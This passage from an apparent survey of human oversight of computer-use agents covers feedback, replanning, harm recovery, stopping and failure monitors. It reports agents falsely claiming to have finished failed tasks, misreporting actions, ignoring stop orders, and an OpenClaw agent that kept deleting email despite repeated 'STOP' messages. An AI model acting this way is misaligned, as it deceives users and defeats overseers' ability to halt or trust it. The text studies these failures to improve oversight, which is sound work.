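- An organisation plants known errors in the agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer misses one, they take a break or get more training. This suits people who review agents' work all day better than a family buying tickets.

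These proposals come from a position paper, and there is little evidence that they would work with computer-use agents. In the coding study, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If that pattern is real, a planted error would keep a reviewer alert only briefly, but the second figure comes from just six people.

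Passi and Singh recommend showing a few telling signs instead of everything the agent did. A biologist in their study checks an analysis of walking flies by plotting the movement of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they don't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot can't catch every error. For example, the labels can be off by one video frame while the plot still looks fine.

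For the tickets, it would help to show the parent the full date from the site's basket before payment, beside the date they wrote down. The difference between "Saturday the 12th" and "Saturday the 19th" is hard to miss. If the parent typed only "next Saturday", the two dates would seem to match even if the agent had picked the wrong Saturday.

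## Revising the plan from feedback

Replanning means changing the remaining subtasks after feedback or an unexpected event. For example, a parent who spots the wrong date in the basket has to get the agent to fix it. Replanning works better when the feedback is more informative.

### Five kinds of feedback

Suppose the family chose a 10:00 entry on Saturday the 12th, but it sells out before the agent reaches the booking page. Twelve entry times are left that weekend, five on Saturday and seven on Sunday. The agent proposes Sunday at 10:00, and the parent can respond in several ways.

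| Feedback | What the agent learns | What should change in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rejection: "No" | One time is ruled out and eleven remain | Only the proposal. The agent should ask whether the problem is the day or the time |
| Reason: "We're busy on Sunday" | All seven Sunday times are ruled out and five remain | The agent looks for a slot on Saturday only |
| Edited step: "Choose Saturday at 14:00" | One time is acceptable | The slot subtask gets a new done criterion, and the agent rechecks the price |
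| Changed goal: "Let's go on the 19th and bring Grandma" | The date and the number of tickets are different | Every remaining subtask. The agent should also ask whether the $150 limit still applies |
| Takeover: the parent clicks Saturday at 14:00 | One time is acceptable, and these clicks select it | The agent confirms the slot in the booking summary, marks the subtask complete and moves on to the tickets |

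A rejection with no explanation gives the agent the least information, but it is often the only alternative to "Approve" on the screen. In the Magentic-UI study by Mozannar and colleagues, four of the 12 participants asked for a third option when the system requested their approval.

An edit is precise, but it doesn't help much if circumstances change again. If 14:00 sells out too, the agent can't tell whether 14:30 would work. If the parent adds "any time after lunch is fine", the agent doesn't have to ask again. A takeover has the same weakness, because it shows a choice without the reason. The agent shouldn't conclude from one click that the family prefers afternoons.

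An edit to one step can also change the goal. If the parent changes "Add four tickets" to "Add five tickets", the later check for four tickets is wrong and the price limit may be too low. The agent therefore has to compare an edited step with the rest of the plan.

### Takeover in CowPilot

Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025), in *COWPILOT*, describe a Chrome extension that lets a person and an agent take turns on the same page:

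1. The agent proposes its next action. The extension highlights the target on the page and shows the agent's reasoning.
2. The person has up to five seconds to object. If they do nothing, the agent carries out the action.
3. If the person pauses the agent or rejects the action, the extension starts recording what they do on the page.
4. A language model removes irrelevant events from the recording and translates the rest into the agent's own action format, with a short description of each action.
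5. When the person presses "resume", the recording stops. The agent chooses its next action with the person's actions in its history alongside its own.

In the aquarium case, the parent might pause the agent when it highlights Sunday, click Saturday and 14:00, and press "resume". Because the agent's history now includes those two clicks, it has less reason to choose a slot again. When someone takes over the browser in Magentic-UI, the interface instead prompts them to tell the agent about any changes they made.

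Ou and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 WebArena tasks, with these average results:

| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Agent's steps | Person's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 |
| Person with Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 |

With GPT-4o, people performed 15.2% of the steps and paused the agent less than once per task. They usually stepped in when the agent repeated an invalid action or made an obvious mistake, such as opening "Customers" to look for an order. The agent often recovered well afterwards, and it took the final step in 52% of tasks.

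CowPilot's jump from 48% to 95% is too large to dismiss, but its six-point lead over a person working alone amounts to fewer than two tasks. Three of the paper's authors played the users, and they knew the system far better than a typical parent would. The agent also judges whether it has succeeded, although the person can overrule it. With the weaker Llama model, people did almost half of the steps and completed slightly fewer tasks than they did alone.

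The share of steps also understates the person's work. Someone using CowPilot has five seconds to read each proposal and stop it, and Ou and colleagues didn't measure time or attention. Treating silence as permission is reasonable for closing a pop-up but not for clicking "Pay now", because a parent who looked away for six seconds would have bought the tickets. Microsoft's Copilot Studio never counts an unanswered request as permission.

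### Repairing one subtask or replanning the rest

After feedback, the agent can repair the subtask that failed or rewrite the rest of the plan. Magentic-UI's Orchestrator rewrites the rest and asks the person to approve the new plan. Repair is enough if the later subtasks can still use the repaired result. For example, the agent can move the entry from 10:00 to 14:00 with a repair, as long as it rereads the total, since afternoon tickets may cost a different amount. If the person moves the visit to the 19th and adds Grandma, the agent has to rewrite the rest of the plan.

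Lobo and colleagues give an example of a person repairing a plan in StructuredAgent's tree of subtasks. The task was to plan a drive between the home cities of the 1980 and 1991 Super Bowl champions. The agent assumed these were Pittsburgh and Washington, and planned to enter them into a map without looking up either winner. The person inserted three subtasks: find the 1980 champions and their home city, do the same for 1991, and return to the map with the results. The agent then found the 599-kilometre route from Pittsburgh to East Rutherford, New Jersey, where the New York Giants play.

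The person only had to point out the missing research, not supply the right city, and they could make the same kind of correction at any level of the tree. But the example is only an illustration, so it doesn't show how often people would spot such a gap. It also leaves the year ambiguous, and better subtasks don't settle whether the person meant the season or the January in which the final was played. The Giants won the game in January 1991, while Washington won the title for the 1991 season. The agent's pair of cities was wrong on either reading, since Pittsburgh won the game in January 1980 but not the title for the 1980 season.

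StructuredAgent can also repair its own plans, which helps considerably but takes many more steps. On the 60 hard shopping tasks, repair without alternative strategies raised the success rate from 16.7% to 35.0% according to one AI judge, and from 6.8% to 20.0% according to a stricter one. The average number of browser steps rose from 12 to 46, so a user who later checks the trace would have almost four times as many steps to review.

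### Going back to an earlier point

Repair often requires the agent to return to a point before the mistake. In *Lost in Recovery* (October 2026), Bang, Park and colleagues took OSWorld tasks that the open model EvoCUA-32B had failed and restored the computer to different points in each failed run. Given the same number of new attempts, the agent succeeded more often when it resumed one step before the error than when it started over. The advantage was greatest when it had few attempts.

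In that experiment the researchers restored the computer perfectly. An agent on a live website has to get back to the earlier state by itself, and it can be wrong about whether it has. Bang and colleagues therefore use a demanding test. They take a successful run, lead the agent astray partway through, and let it try to return. The recovery counts only if the screen matches the earlier one and the remaining original actions, replayed from there, still complete the task. The replay is needed because the booking page might show no entry time selected while the basket still contains four tickets for Sunday.

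Agents rarely returned to an earlier screen unprompted, and EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1% of the time. When the researchers told agents to restore a particular earlier screen, recovery rates rose by an average of about 18 percentage points. General-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 improved most. Feedback such as "Go back to the list of entry times" is therefore useful, because the agent can often do this but probably won't try it by itself.

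The effect on whole tasks was much smaller. Recovery instructions raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 39.4% to between 40.2% and 44.3%, depending on how much history the model received. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. The last two changes are within the variation between runs. But a failed recovery can do damage. In one run, a terminal window covered the screen after the recovery attempt, but the agent scrolled for "Times New Roman" as if the font menu were still open.

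### What a revision has to preserve

A revision should keep completed steps so that the agent doesn't repeat work. StructuredAgent's instructions for repairing a node let the model remove only subtasks that haven't succeeded and add only ones it hasn't tried. A subtask wrongly marked as complete therefore stays in the plan too. A website can also undo a completed step. For example, changing the entry time on a ticket site can empty the basket. Before relying on a completed step, the agent should check that its done criterion still holds.

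Some effects of the agent's earlier actions remain after the plan is revised. If the agent has already bought four non-refundable tickets for the 19th, a revised plan that begins "Buy four tickets for Saturday the 12th" would leave the family with eight. The revised plan has to record the first purchase, and probably has to include a request to exchange those tickets before the agent pays for any more.

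When the plan changes, an earlier approval still covers only what the parent agreed to. Suppose the parent approved $138 for the 10:00 entry, and the revised plan uses the 14:00 entry, which costs $146. The agent needs a new approval even though the total is below the family's $150 limit, because the parent hasn't agreed to that price or time. Refusals should also carry over, so that a reseller the parent has turned down doesn't reappear in the next version of the plan.

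This can lead to the repeated approval requests that some Magentic-UI users found excessive. A sensible compromise is to treat the parent's own edit as approval of that change, and to ask again only if the agent has changed something else or is about to pay.

### Recovering from harm

When an agent has already caused harm, repairing it becomes more urgent than finishing the original task. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent should get from a harmful state to a safe one in a way that people approve of. In one scenario, an agent has posted a file of sensitive employee information in a company's public chat channel. It deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team can open the file, shares it in the right channel and explains the error, but it can't reverse any disclosure that has already happened.

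To find out what people want from a recovery, the researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare plans and explain their choices. From the explanations they drew eight criteria:

- how thoroughly the plan deals with the harm
- how well it focuses on the core problem
- how likely it is to work
- how quickly the agent can carry it out
- whether it prevents a recurrence
- whether it avoids new harm
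- how well it informs the people affected
- whether it respects their choices

They then collected 1,130 judgments. In each, a person rated two plans on these criteria and picked the better one. People tended to favour quick, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones. Priorities also depended on the setting. In scenarios about mental health support, for example, communication and respect for choice mattered more.

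Li and colleagues used the judgments to train a small reward model, which scores plans by how much people are likely to prefer them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten recovery plans for each task, the reward model picked one, and Claude carried it out. In a second version, GPT-4.1 picked the plan using the written criteria. They compared both versions with Claude working without a selector.

The test set, BackBench, has 50 tasks on a simulated Ubuntu desktop, such as recovering files or stopping malicious programs. They cover 25 situations, each with a limit of 15 steps and again with a limit of 50. Human judges compared pairs of complete recovery attempts, and the researchers converted their choices into ratings like those in chess. If system i is rated Δ points above system j, the estimated chance that a judge prefers i is

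P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

The reward model gained 120 points over Claude alone, so judges would prefer its recovery about 67% of the time. The written criteria gained 75 points over Claude alone, so judges would prefer their recovery about 61% of the time. The 45-point gap between the two means judges would choose the reward model's recovery over that of the written criteria only about 56% of the time. Both versions helped most under the 15-step limit, where an agent that chooses a poor plan has few steps left to try another.

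These are preferences between two attempts, so they don't show how often either attempt repaired the damage. The agents also received a description of the situation and an instruction to fix it, whereas an agent in real use would first have to notice that it had caused harm.

People also disagreed considerably about what makes a good recovery. Two annotators rated 130 of the pairs, and their Cohen's kappa was only 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both plans in a pair were equally popular overall, that would mean the annotators picked the same one about 58% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in values, but hurried or careless ratings could also produce a low score.

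A plan that suits most people may not suit the person affected. An agent that has bought a family tickets for the wrong Saturday could request an exchange at once, buy the right tickets and try to resell the others, or keep the tickets because the family might be free that day. If no option is about to expire, the agent should ask the parent who requested the tickets.

### Keeping corrections for later tasks

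A correction is more useful if the agent can reuse it. When Magentic-UI finishes a task, the person can have it save a plan. A language model reads the whole trace, including the person's messages, and writes a list of steps that the person can inspect and edit. They can rerun the plan as it is or attach it to a new request. An optional setting lets the system search the saved plans automatically and give the Orchestrator the most relevant one as a hint. Mozannar and colleagues didn't test saved plans in their user study, so it is unclear how much these plans help.

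The evidence is better for expert corrections. In *ColorBrowserAgent* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts studied an agent's failures on WebArena and wrote 52 short tips about how the sites work, which took less than one person-day. At each step, the agent looks up relevant tips by web address, keywords and page appearance. A second component, the Summarizer, compares the agent's actions with the tips and redirects the agent if it departs from them.

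| Test | Without tips | With tips |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite (165 tasks) | 65.4% | 72.6% |
| WebChoreArena (longer tasks on the same sites) | 34.4% | 47.4% |

The first gain, about 12 tasks, comes partly from correcting known mistakes, because WebArena-Lite is a subset of the WebArena tasks that the experts drew on. WebChoreArena is a fairer test because its tasks were new to both the agent and the experts, and the gain there was larger. But both tests use the same websites, so neither shows that a tip learned on one site helps on another.

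To make tips reusable, the researchers encouraged the experts to state when each tip applied, what to do, any precondition and the purpose. A tip about buying one particular pair of socks was too narrow. A good tip was that shoppers must select a size before adding anything to the cart, even when there is only one size. On the aquarium's site, "The basket is empty until you press Continue" would be similarly useful. "Choose 14:00 if the morning has sold out" would be too narrow, because it applies one family's choice on one day to everyone.

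Some of the 52 tips have this problem. One tells the agent to commit code changes to a project's main branch unless the task asks for a separate one. That may be the right default for WebArena, but in many software teams it would bypass the review that a separate branch is meant to allow. The agent can't tell from the page whether a team follows that policy. The Summarizer could make this worse by pushing an agent that had chosen correctly back towards the bad tip. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often the agent applied a tip where it didn't belong.

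A parent who saves the aquarium plan can reduce this risk by editing it. The steps for using the site's calendar will probably work next time, but the parent should replace the date, entry time, number of tickets and price limit with questions, and delete the old approval to pay $138.

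## Deciding when to stop

An agent can always revise its plan again. If the aquarium has no places left on Saturday the 12th, the agent can keep rearranging subtasks, reloading the calendar and trying other sellers until something ends the run. A run can end for several reasons, and what the parent needs to know depends on the reason.

### Six reasons to stop

| Reason | On the sold-out ticket site | What the agent should hand back |
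|---|---|---|
| Goal met | A cancellation frees four places and the agent buys them | The order number, date, entry time, tickets and total, copied from the confirmation page |
| Goal impossible | No seller has four places on Saturday | The evidence, the sellers it checked, the nearest alternatives, and a statement that it bought nothing |
| No progress | The calendar keeps reloading without showing any times | What it tried, the last screen, and a statement that it doesn't know whether places remain |
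| Budget spent | The agent reaches its step limit while still looking | The finished and unfinished subtasks, and anything about to expire, such as a hold on tickets |
| Authority exhausted | Only a reseller has places, and the parent has ruled resellers out | The offer, and the permission the agent would need to accept it |
| Order to halt | The parent presses stop while the agent is joining a waiting list | What it has done, what may still take effect, and what the parent can undo |

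A greyed-out Saturday shows only that the aquarium's own site is selling no tickets for that day at the moment, so the agent can't tell from it whether the booking is impossible or just not allowed. The aquarium may be full, or resellers, which the parent has banned, may still have tickets. If the agent reports "impossible" in the second case, the family won't know that the parent could lift the ban. A calendar that failed to load can also look much like one that has sold out.

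*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) argues that an agent should stop and report the conflict when an instruction contradicts itself or what is on the screen. For example, an instruction that gives the date as "Saturday the 13th" contains a conflict if the 13th is a Sunday.

### When to stop planning and begin

Planning needs its own stopping point. Magentic-UI (Mozannar et al.) lets people revise a plan until they accept it, so a parent trying to book a place for Saturday could revise the plan for an hour without learning whether any places are available.

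The agent can reasonably begin when further discussion wouldn't change its next few actions, or when it has to check the site to answer the open question. Opening the calendar takes seconds and commits the family to nothing. More planning doesn't reliably help. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, an agent that merged eight candidate plans did worse than one that simply acted.

The parent and the agent need to agree on what would count as success, how much the agent may spend and which sellers it may use, because otherwise the agent can't tell when to stop. They can leave the steps open. *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu et al., 2026) takes this approach with a desktop agent. Before acting, the agent lists conditions that the final screen must meet, without fixing the order of its actions. Starting before the steps are settled is safe only for actions the family can undo.

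### Can a capable agent tell when it has finished?

It seems natural to let a good agent decide for itself when the work is done:

1. An agent that can do a task knows what the finished result looks like.
2. An agent that knows this can tell from the screen whether it has got there.
3. The agent reports what it finds.
4. Therefore, people can trust a capable agent's completion claims.

The CURA study by Kumar and colleagues is a good test because its agent scored above the human reference on OSWorld, with a mean of 82.9. Its 361 runs ended as follows:

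| | Fully solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent claimed completion | 267 | 64 |
| Agent made no claim | 23 | 7 |

In 64 of the 71 failed runs, the agent falsely claimed to have completed the task, and only three of those claims mentioned any obstacle. Six of the other seven runs ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the seventh. The agent had a command for reporting failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

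When the agent claimed to have completed a task, it was right in 267 of 331 cases, or 80.7%, barely above the 80.3% success rate across all runs. It claimed completion after 92% of its successes and 90% of its failures, so a person who knew its overall success rate would have learned almost nothing from the claim.

A more capable agent's claims are right more often, as the argument implies. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker model, solved 32.1% of the same tasks, and its claims were right 44.9% of the time. But the stronger agent's claims were right more often because it solved more tasks, not because it was better at telling its successes from its failures.

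An agent can misjudge when to stop because it doesn't know what the finished result should look like. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style. In other runs, the agent seems to have noticed a problem without reporting it. In one, it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then declared the task done. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception.

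Their results come from one system, but false claims are common in others too. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) found that 111 of 125 failures of ParaGUI, which divides desktop work among agents running in parallel, ended with a false report of success. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents asked to review sets of files left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report.

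Claiming completion less often doesn't make an agent's claims more accurate. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered web tasks to make them harder. Four of six text-based agents ended nearly every run with a completion claim, and 54% to 85% of those claims were false. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 claimed completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those claims were false.

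In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a set of robot tasks, agents that ended an attempt had to state whether they had succeeded. OpenAI's Astra correctly reported failure in 70.0% of its failed attempts, while two systems running Claude Opus did so in 36.8% and 29.3%. Robot tasks differ a good deal from browser tasks such as buying tickets, but the gap suggests that how often agents falsely claim success depends on the model and its setup, and that developers could reduce these false claims.

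### Checking a completion claim

Han and colleagues end a run only if the agent's claim that it has finished passes two checks. The agent first compares the screen with its list of conditions. If they all seem to hold, the model rereads the original request in a second call and looks for direct visual evidence of each condition.

In one task, the agent had to turn the slide numbers in a presentation red. It changed one master slide and claimed to have finished, and the judge rejected the claim because the number was still grey. The agent looked up instructions, found a second master slide and changed that too. The judge rejected the next claim because the agent hadn't saved the file. The agent saved it, and the judge accepted the result.

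Across all 361 OSWorld tasks, these checks modestly reduced false claims by Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 105 to 91, and its success rate rose from 68.8% to 71.7%. However, 91.9% of the remaining failures ended with a false claim. With the weaker Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of 50 steps, the success rate was lower with the checks (63.1%) than without them (66.0%), perhaps because verification used up steps the agent needed for the task.

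Similar checks for the tickets could catch an agent that stopped at the basket or never received an order number. They would be less useful if the agent misread "next Saturday", because it derives the conditions it checks from the same request.

### Checking whether the task is possible

Before taking any action that could change something, the agent that Kumar and colleagues studied checks whether the computer can do what the person wants. It searches the web, reads files, inspects windows and runs harmless commands. It refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks in the test and none of the possible ones. An agent buying tickets could similarly open the calendar before asking the parent about entry times and the children's ages.

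Feasibility checks are most valuable if agents otherwise persist with impossible tasks, and many do. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made solvable tasks impossible by taking away tools:

1. They ran each task with three strong models and kept the successful runs.
2. They identified the tools that every successful run had used.
3. They removed those tools. A payment task, for example, might lose the only tool that can pay.

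This produced 1,036 tasks. Human reviewers checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that about 94% were impossible. Nine models had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it. The rate at which they wrongly continued ranged from 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B). In the payment example, stopping early cost less than a tenth as much as carrying on until the task failed.

Cheng and colleagues also report that dividing the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6% to 17.5%. The comparison may cover only DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because the first figure matches that model's rate, while the average for all nine models was about 49%. The rate of wrongly continuing is also a limited score because an agent that refused every task would get zero, the best possible result.

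A newer agent did much better on desktop tasks. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), released in November, tested an agent without its usual probing stage on 50 tasks, 14 of them impossible. The agent declared all 14 infeasible, but it also gave up on one task that earlier runs had completed, after finding that neither of two photo editors was installed. This was a single small run, but it suggests that some current agents can recognise impossible tasks without a separate check, at some risk of abandoning possible ones.

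Impossible tasks also help catch false claims. As *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out, any success an agent reports on a task with no valid solution must involve an unintended shortcut. If no Saturday tickets are on sale and the agent reports buying four, it either bought something else, such as Sunday tickets, or bought nothing.

### CURA's running alarm

A task can pass a feasibility check and still go wrong later. CURA is a separate program that watches the agent's run for signs of trouble without asking the agent how it is doing. At each step t, it combines six signals into a score:

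Sₜ = Σⱼ signⱼ × (sⱼₜ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Here sⱼₜ is the value of signal j at step t, and μⱼ and σⱼ are its normal level and spread, estimated from successful runs. The value of signⱼ is +1 or −1, fixed in advance so that a higher score always means more risk. The signals are:

- how often the agent's recent reasoning includes phrases such as "not working" or "different approach"
- how unusual the step is, judged by its duration, the change on the screen and the amount of text the model wrote
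- how much the next screen differs from the one a model trained on successful runs would predict
- how many tokens, or fragments of words, the agent produced
- how its visits are spread over different screens
- how much the current screen differs from earlier ones

CURA adds the scores up as the run goes on:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − k), with W₀ = 0

W is the accumulated risk, and k is an allowance of 0.5 that CURA subtracts at every step so that small fluctuations don't build up. The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold θ. Statisticians call this method CUSUM, short for cumulative sum.

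With a false-alarm limit of 10%, the alarm threshold θ was 16.97. If S is 1.5 at every step, W rises by one per step and the alarm goes off at step 17. If S then drops to zero, W falls by 0.5 per step, so the alarm responds more to prolonged trouble than to a single odd screen.

To choose θ, Kumar and colleagues start with a strict threshold and lower it in stages. At each stage they test the false-alarm rate on successful runs that they didn't use to build the monitor. They keep the last threshold for which the test shows the rate is within the budget α. With 95% confidence, at most a fraction α of successful runs will then set off the alarm.

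| False-alarm budget | Successful runs that set off the alarm | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

At the 10% budget, these rates mean alarms on 30 of the 71 failed runs and 19 of the 290 successful ones, so about three in five alarms would be correct. Among runs with no alarm, 13% would still have failed, compared with 20% of all runs.

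The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many failures CURA will catch or whether the work is correct. It also depends on new runs resembling the old ones. When Kumar and colleagues applied the same threshold to an agent with a stronger planner, the false-alarm rate tripled.

Once a run is over, its total token count identifies failure almost as well as CURA's combination of signals. Failed runs tend to be longer, and token count alone separated them from successful ones with a score of 0.802, where 0.5 is chance. CURA scored 0.828, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. CURA's advantage appears during the run, before its total length is known. On runs held back for testing, CURA caught 41% of failures at the 10% budget and 56% at the 20% budget, while an alarm based only on tokens caught 34% and 38%. At the 5% budget, the token alarm caught slightly more, 27% against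 24%.

CURA detects when an agent is struggling, but agents often fail without struggling. At the 10% budget, it caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications, but only 22% in browser tasks and none in document or media-player tasks. In the failures it missed, the agent usually acted quickly and confidently. If an agent misread "next Saturday" and bought tickets for the 19th without difficulty, the run would look successful.

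### What to do when the alarm goes off

Ending the run at the alarm would be a poor default. When the threshold was set to give 10% false alarms, stopping at the alarm saved 27% of steps but reduced the share of tasks solved from 80.3% to 72.3%, because it also cut off runs that would have succeeded.

Kumar and colleagues got better results by calling on Claude Opus 5 for help. They reran 70 of the failed tasks with the looser 20% threshold. When the alarm went off, Claude Opus 5 looked at the task, the plan, the recent steps and the screen, and could then send the agent a short correction or make it replan, at most twice per run. The alarm went off in 38 of the reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded.

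Having Opus 5 plan all 70 tasks from the start also recovered 23, so the alarm achieved the same result while using the stronger model on about half as many tasks. But ordinary variation between runs could explain 13 of the recoveries in each group, so the help itself may account for only about ten. The two groups also received different kinds of help, and no comparison group received help at random moments, so it is unclear how much the alarm's timing contributed.

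For the family, the alarm could pause the agent and show the parent the current screen. As with any other request, whether to interrupt the parent depends on the stakes. An alarm while the agent is using the calendar might justify a message. If the alarm goes off after the payment, the agent should also check whether it has already placed an order.

### Visible signs of success

Stopping is easier when the site clearly shows that the agent has succeeded. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on WebGames, a set of 53 browser puzzles that each display a password once solved. Magentic-UI replanned in 52.9% of these tasks, roughly the same as its failure rate, because a missing password indicated that the task was unfinished. GAIA's questions provide no such signal, so the agent has to decide whether its answer is good enough.

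On WebVoyager, Magentic-UI's median run took 113.9 seconds when it succeeded and 236.7 seconds when it failed, probably because it tried several approaches in the failed runs. These tests date from April and May 2025, but Kumar and colleagues also found that failed runs were longer. A time limit would still be a crude way to stop an agent, because stopping every WebVoyager run at 114 seconds would have cut off half of the successes.

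A ticket purchase falls between WebGames and GAIA. The confirmation page shows that the site has taken an order, but the agent has to read the date to know whether the order is right. If Saturday has sold out, the family can't get the tickets it wants, and an agent that keeps going until it sees a confirmation page may buy the wrong ones.

A success message can also be false. In one of the altered browser tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item on Amazon. A forged response indicated that the return had gone through, and the model ended the run at step 5 without checking the order status. Opening "My orders" after paying is a better test than trusting the page that loads after the click.

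### Agents that run on or stop early

Benchmarks count false claims of success, but users complain more about agents that don't know when to give up. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, analysed 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and identified 6,623 reports of agents failing to do delegated work as the user expected:

| Problem | Share of reports |
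|---|---|
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Misreporting the actions it took | 10.3% |
| Using far more resources than the task needed | 9.1% |
| Stopping before the task was complete | 4.5% |

Problems with stopping and wasted resources made up 29.0% of reports, the largest share of any of the seven groups. That share grew by about 0.6 percentage points a month. One user reported that an agent had apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

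The posts came mostly from people who write software, and Mittal and colleagues warn that Reddit posts are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. In a separate survey of 73 experienced users, 11 of the 17 who rated the problem of agents running on had experienced it. False completion claims are probably underreported, since people can see an agent going in circles but may never notice that a finished task is wrong. Some users set their own limits on time and repetitions.

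Han and colleagues built such limits into their agent. If it repeats an action twice with no visible effect, it must switch methods, for example from clicking to a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen comes up three times, it must change its strategy. A separate model also reads the recent steps and can ban an action that isn't working. These rules reduced the share of steps that Gemini 3 Flash spent in loops from 4.9% to 2.8%. They hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate at the 100-step limit, because that model rarely got stuck.

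Repetition doesn't show that a task is impossible, and Han and colleagues require separate evidence before the agent gives up. An agent that keeps returning to the same greyed-out Saturday in a calendar might be looking at the wrong month. *Coati* (2026), which describes a phone agent, warns that a loose rule for stopping after repeated failures ends tasks that are still progressing.

New information from the user doesn't necessarily make a failing agent stop sooner. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web agents partway through a task to add, correct or withdraw a requirement. On tasks that the agent failed both with and without an added requirement, all six models wrote more text on average before failing when the requirement was added. If the parent adds "and we need a pushchair space" to a hopeless search, the agent may put more work into the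 search instead of stopping.

### Obeying an order to halt

An order to halt should work whether or not the agent thinks it has finished. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a routine server check and, after they had run one or two commands, told them to stop. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs and ran about 2.5 more commands on average. In half of the runs, the order appeared in the output of a command, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time but still finished the job.

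An agent has some reason to distrust an order to stop that appears in a command's output or on a web page, because anyone who controls the page could have written it. That reason doesn't excuse ignoring a message in the conversation. Models also differ widely in how often they stop, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 16 of 20 runs when the order appeared in the output.

Munirathinam tested six models on a simulated task. They stopped when ordered to in 28 of 120 runs, and Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28. When the surrounding software watched for the order and ended the loop, all 120 runs stopped. Most of the models are old, and none of the tasks took place in a browser, but the software can end the loop whether or not the model follows the order.

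An incident in February 2026 shows what can happen without such a mechanism. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had told an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. The inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction. In the messages Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and finally "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes, while the agent kept issuing commands. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue had to end the program on the computer running it.

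*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build stop controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't overrule them. Even then, stopping one part of the system may leave another running. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that instructions a model has already issued can take effect after the model stops.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring that a run have no further effects once the person sees that it has stopped. It found that common agent frameworks can break this rule when a tool keeps working in the background. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reproduced the problem in its own software. When someone interrupted a 30-second command, the software immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and took effect in all three trials.

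Suppose four Saturday places become free, the agent clicks "Pay now" at the checkout, and a parent presses stop a second later. The software can prevent further clicks, but the site may already be processing the payment. The agent should report that it submitted the payment and doesn't know whether it went through. If it reports that it stopped before paying, the parent may buy the tickets again.

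## Measuring a person and an agent together

If a parent and an agent bought the right tickets together, a benchmark would record a success. That record wouldn't show whether the parent spent two minutes on the errand or twenty, or whether the parent would have been quicker without the agent. To judge how well the two work together, researchers need several measures and a comparison with how each would have done alone.

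### What to measure

- Joint success is the share of tasks in which the pair meets the goal, whoever did the work.
- Active time is the time the person spends writing the request, reading, answering, correcting and checking. It leaves out time when the agent works and the person does something else.
- Interruptions have a number and a value. The value is how much the person's answers improve the result.
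- The person's share of steps is the proportion of actions on the interface that they carry out themselves.
- Harmful actions completed need their own count, because a run can succeed and still do damage.
- Errors left unnoticed are those the person doesn't know about when they accept the work. Researchers can count them only if they know the right answer independently.

*OSWorld 2.0* includes checks for side effects in some tasks. In one run, the agent uploaded a code repository as the user had asked, but leaked a secret key with it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that most benchmarks measure whether an agent working alone produces a given output, not how well it supports human oversight, so unnoticed errors seldom appear in published scores.

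An invented example shows how the measures can conflict. Suppose 100 families try the ticket errand under each of four conditions. System A asks the parent about almost every step, while System B asks only about the date and the payment.

| | Agent alone | Parent alone | Parent with A | Parent with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families with the right tickets | 70 | 92 | 96 | 91 |
| Families who paid for wrong tickets | 18 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
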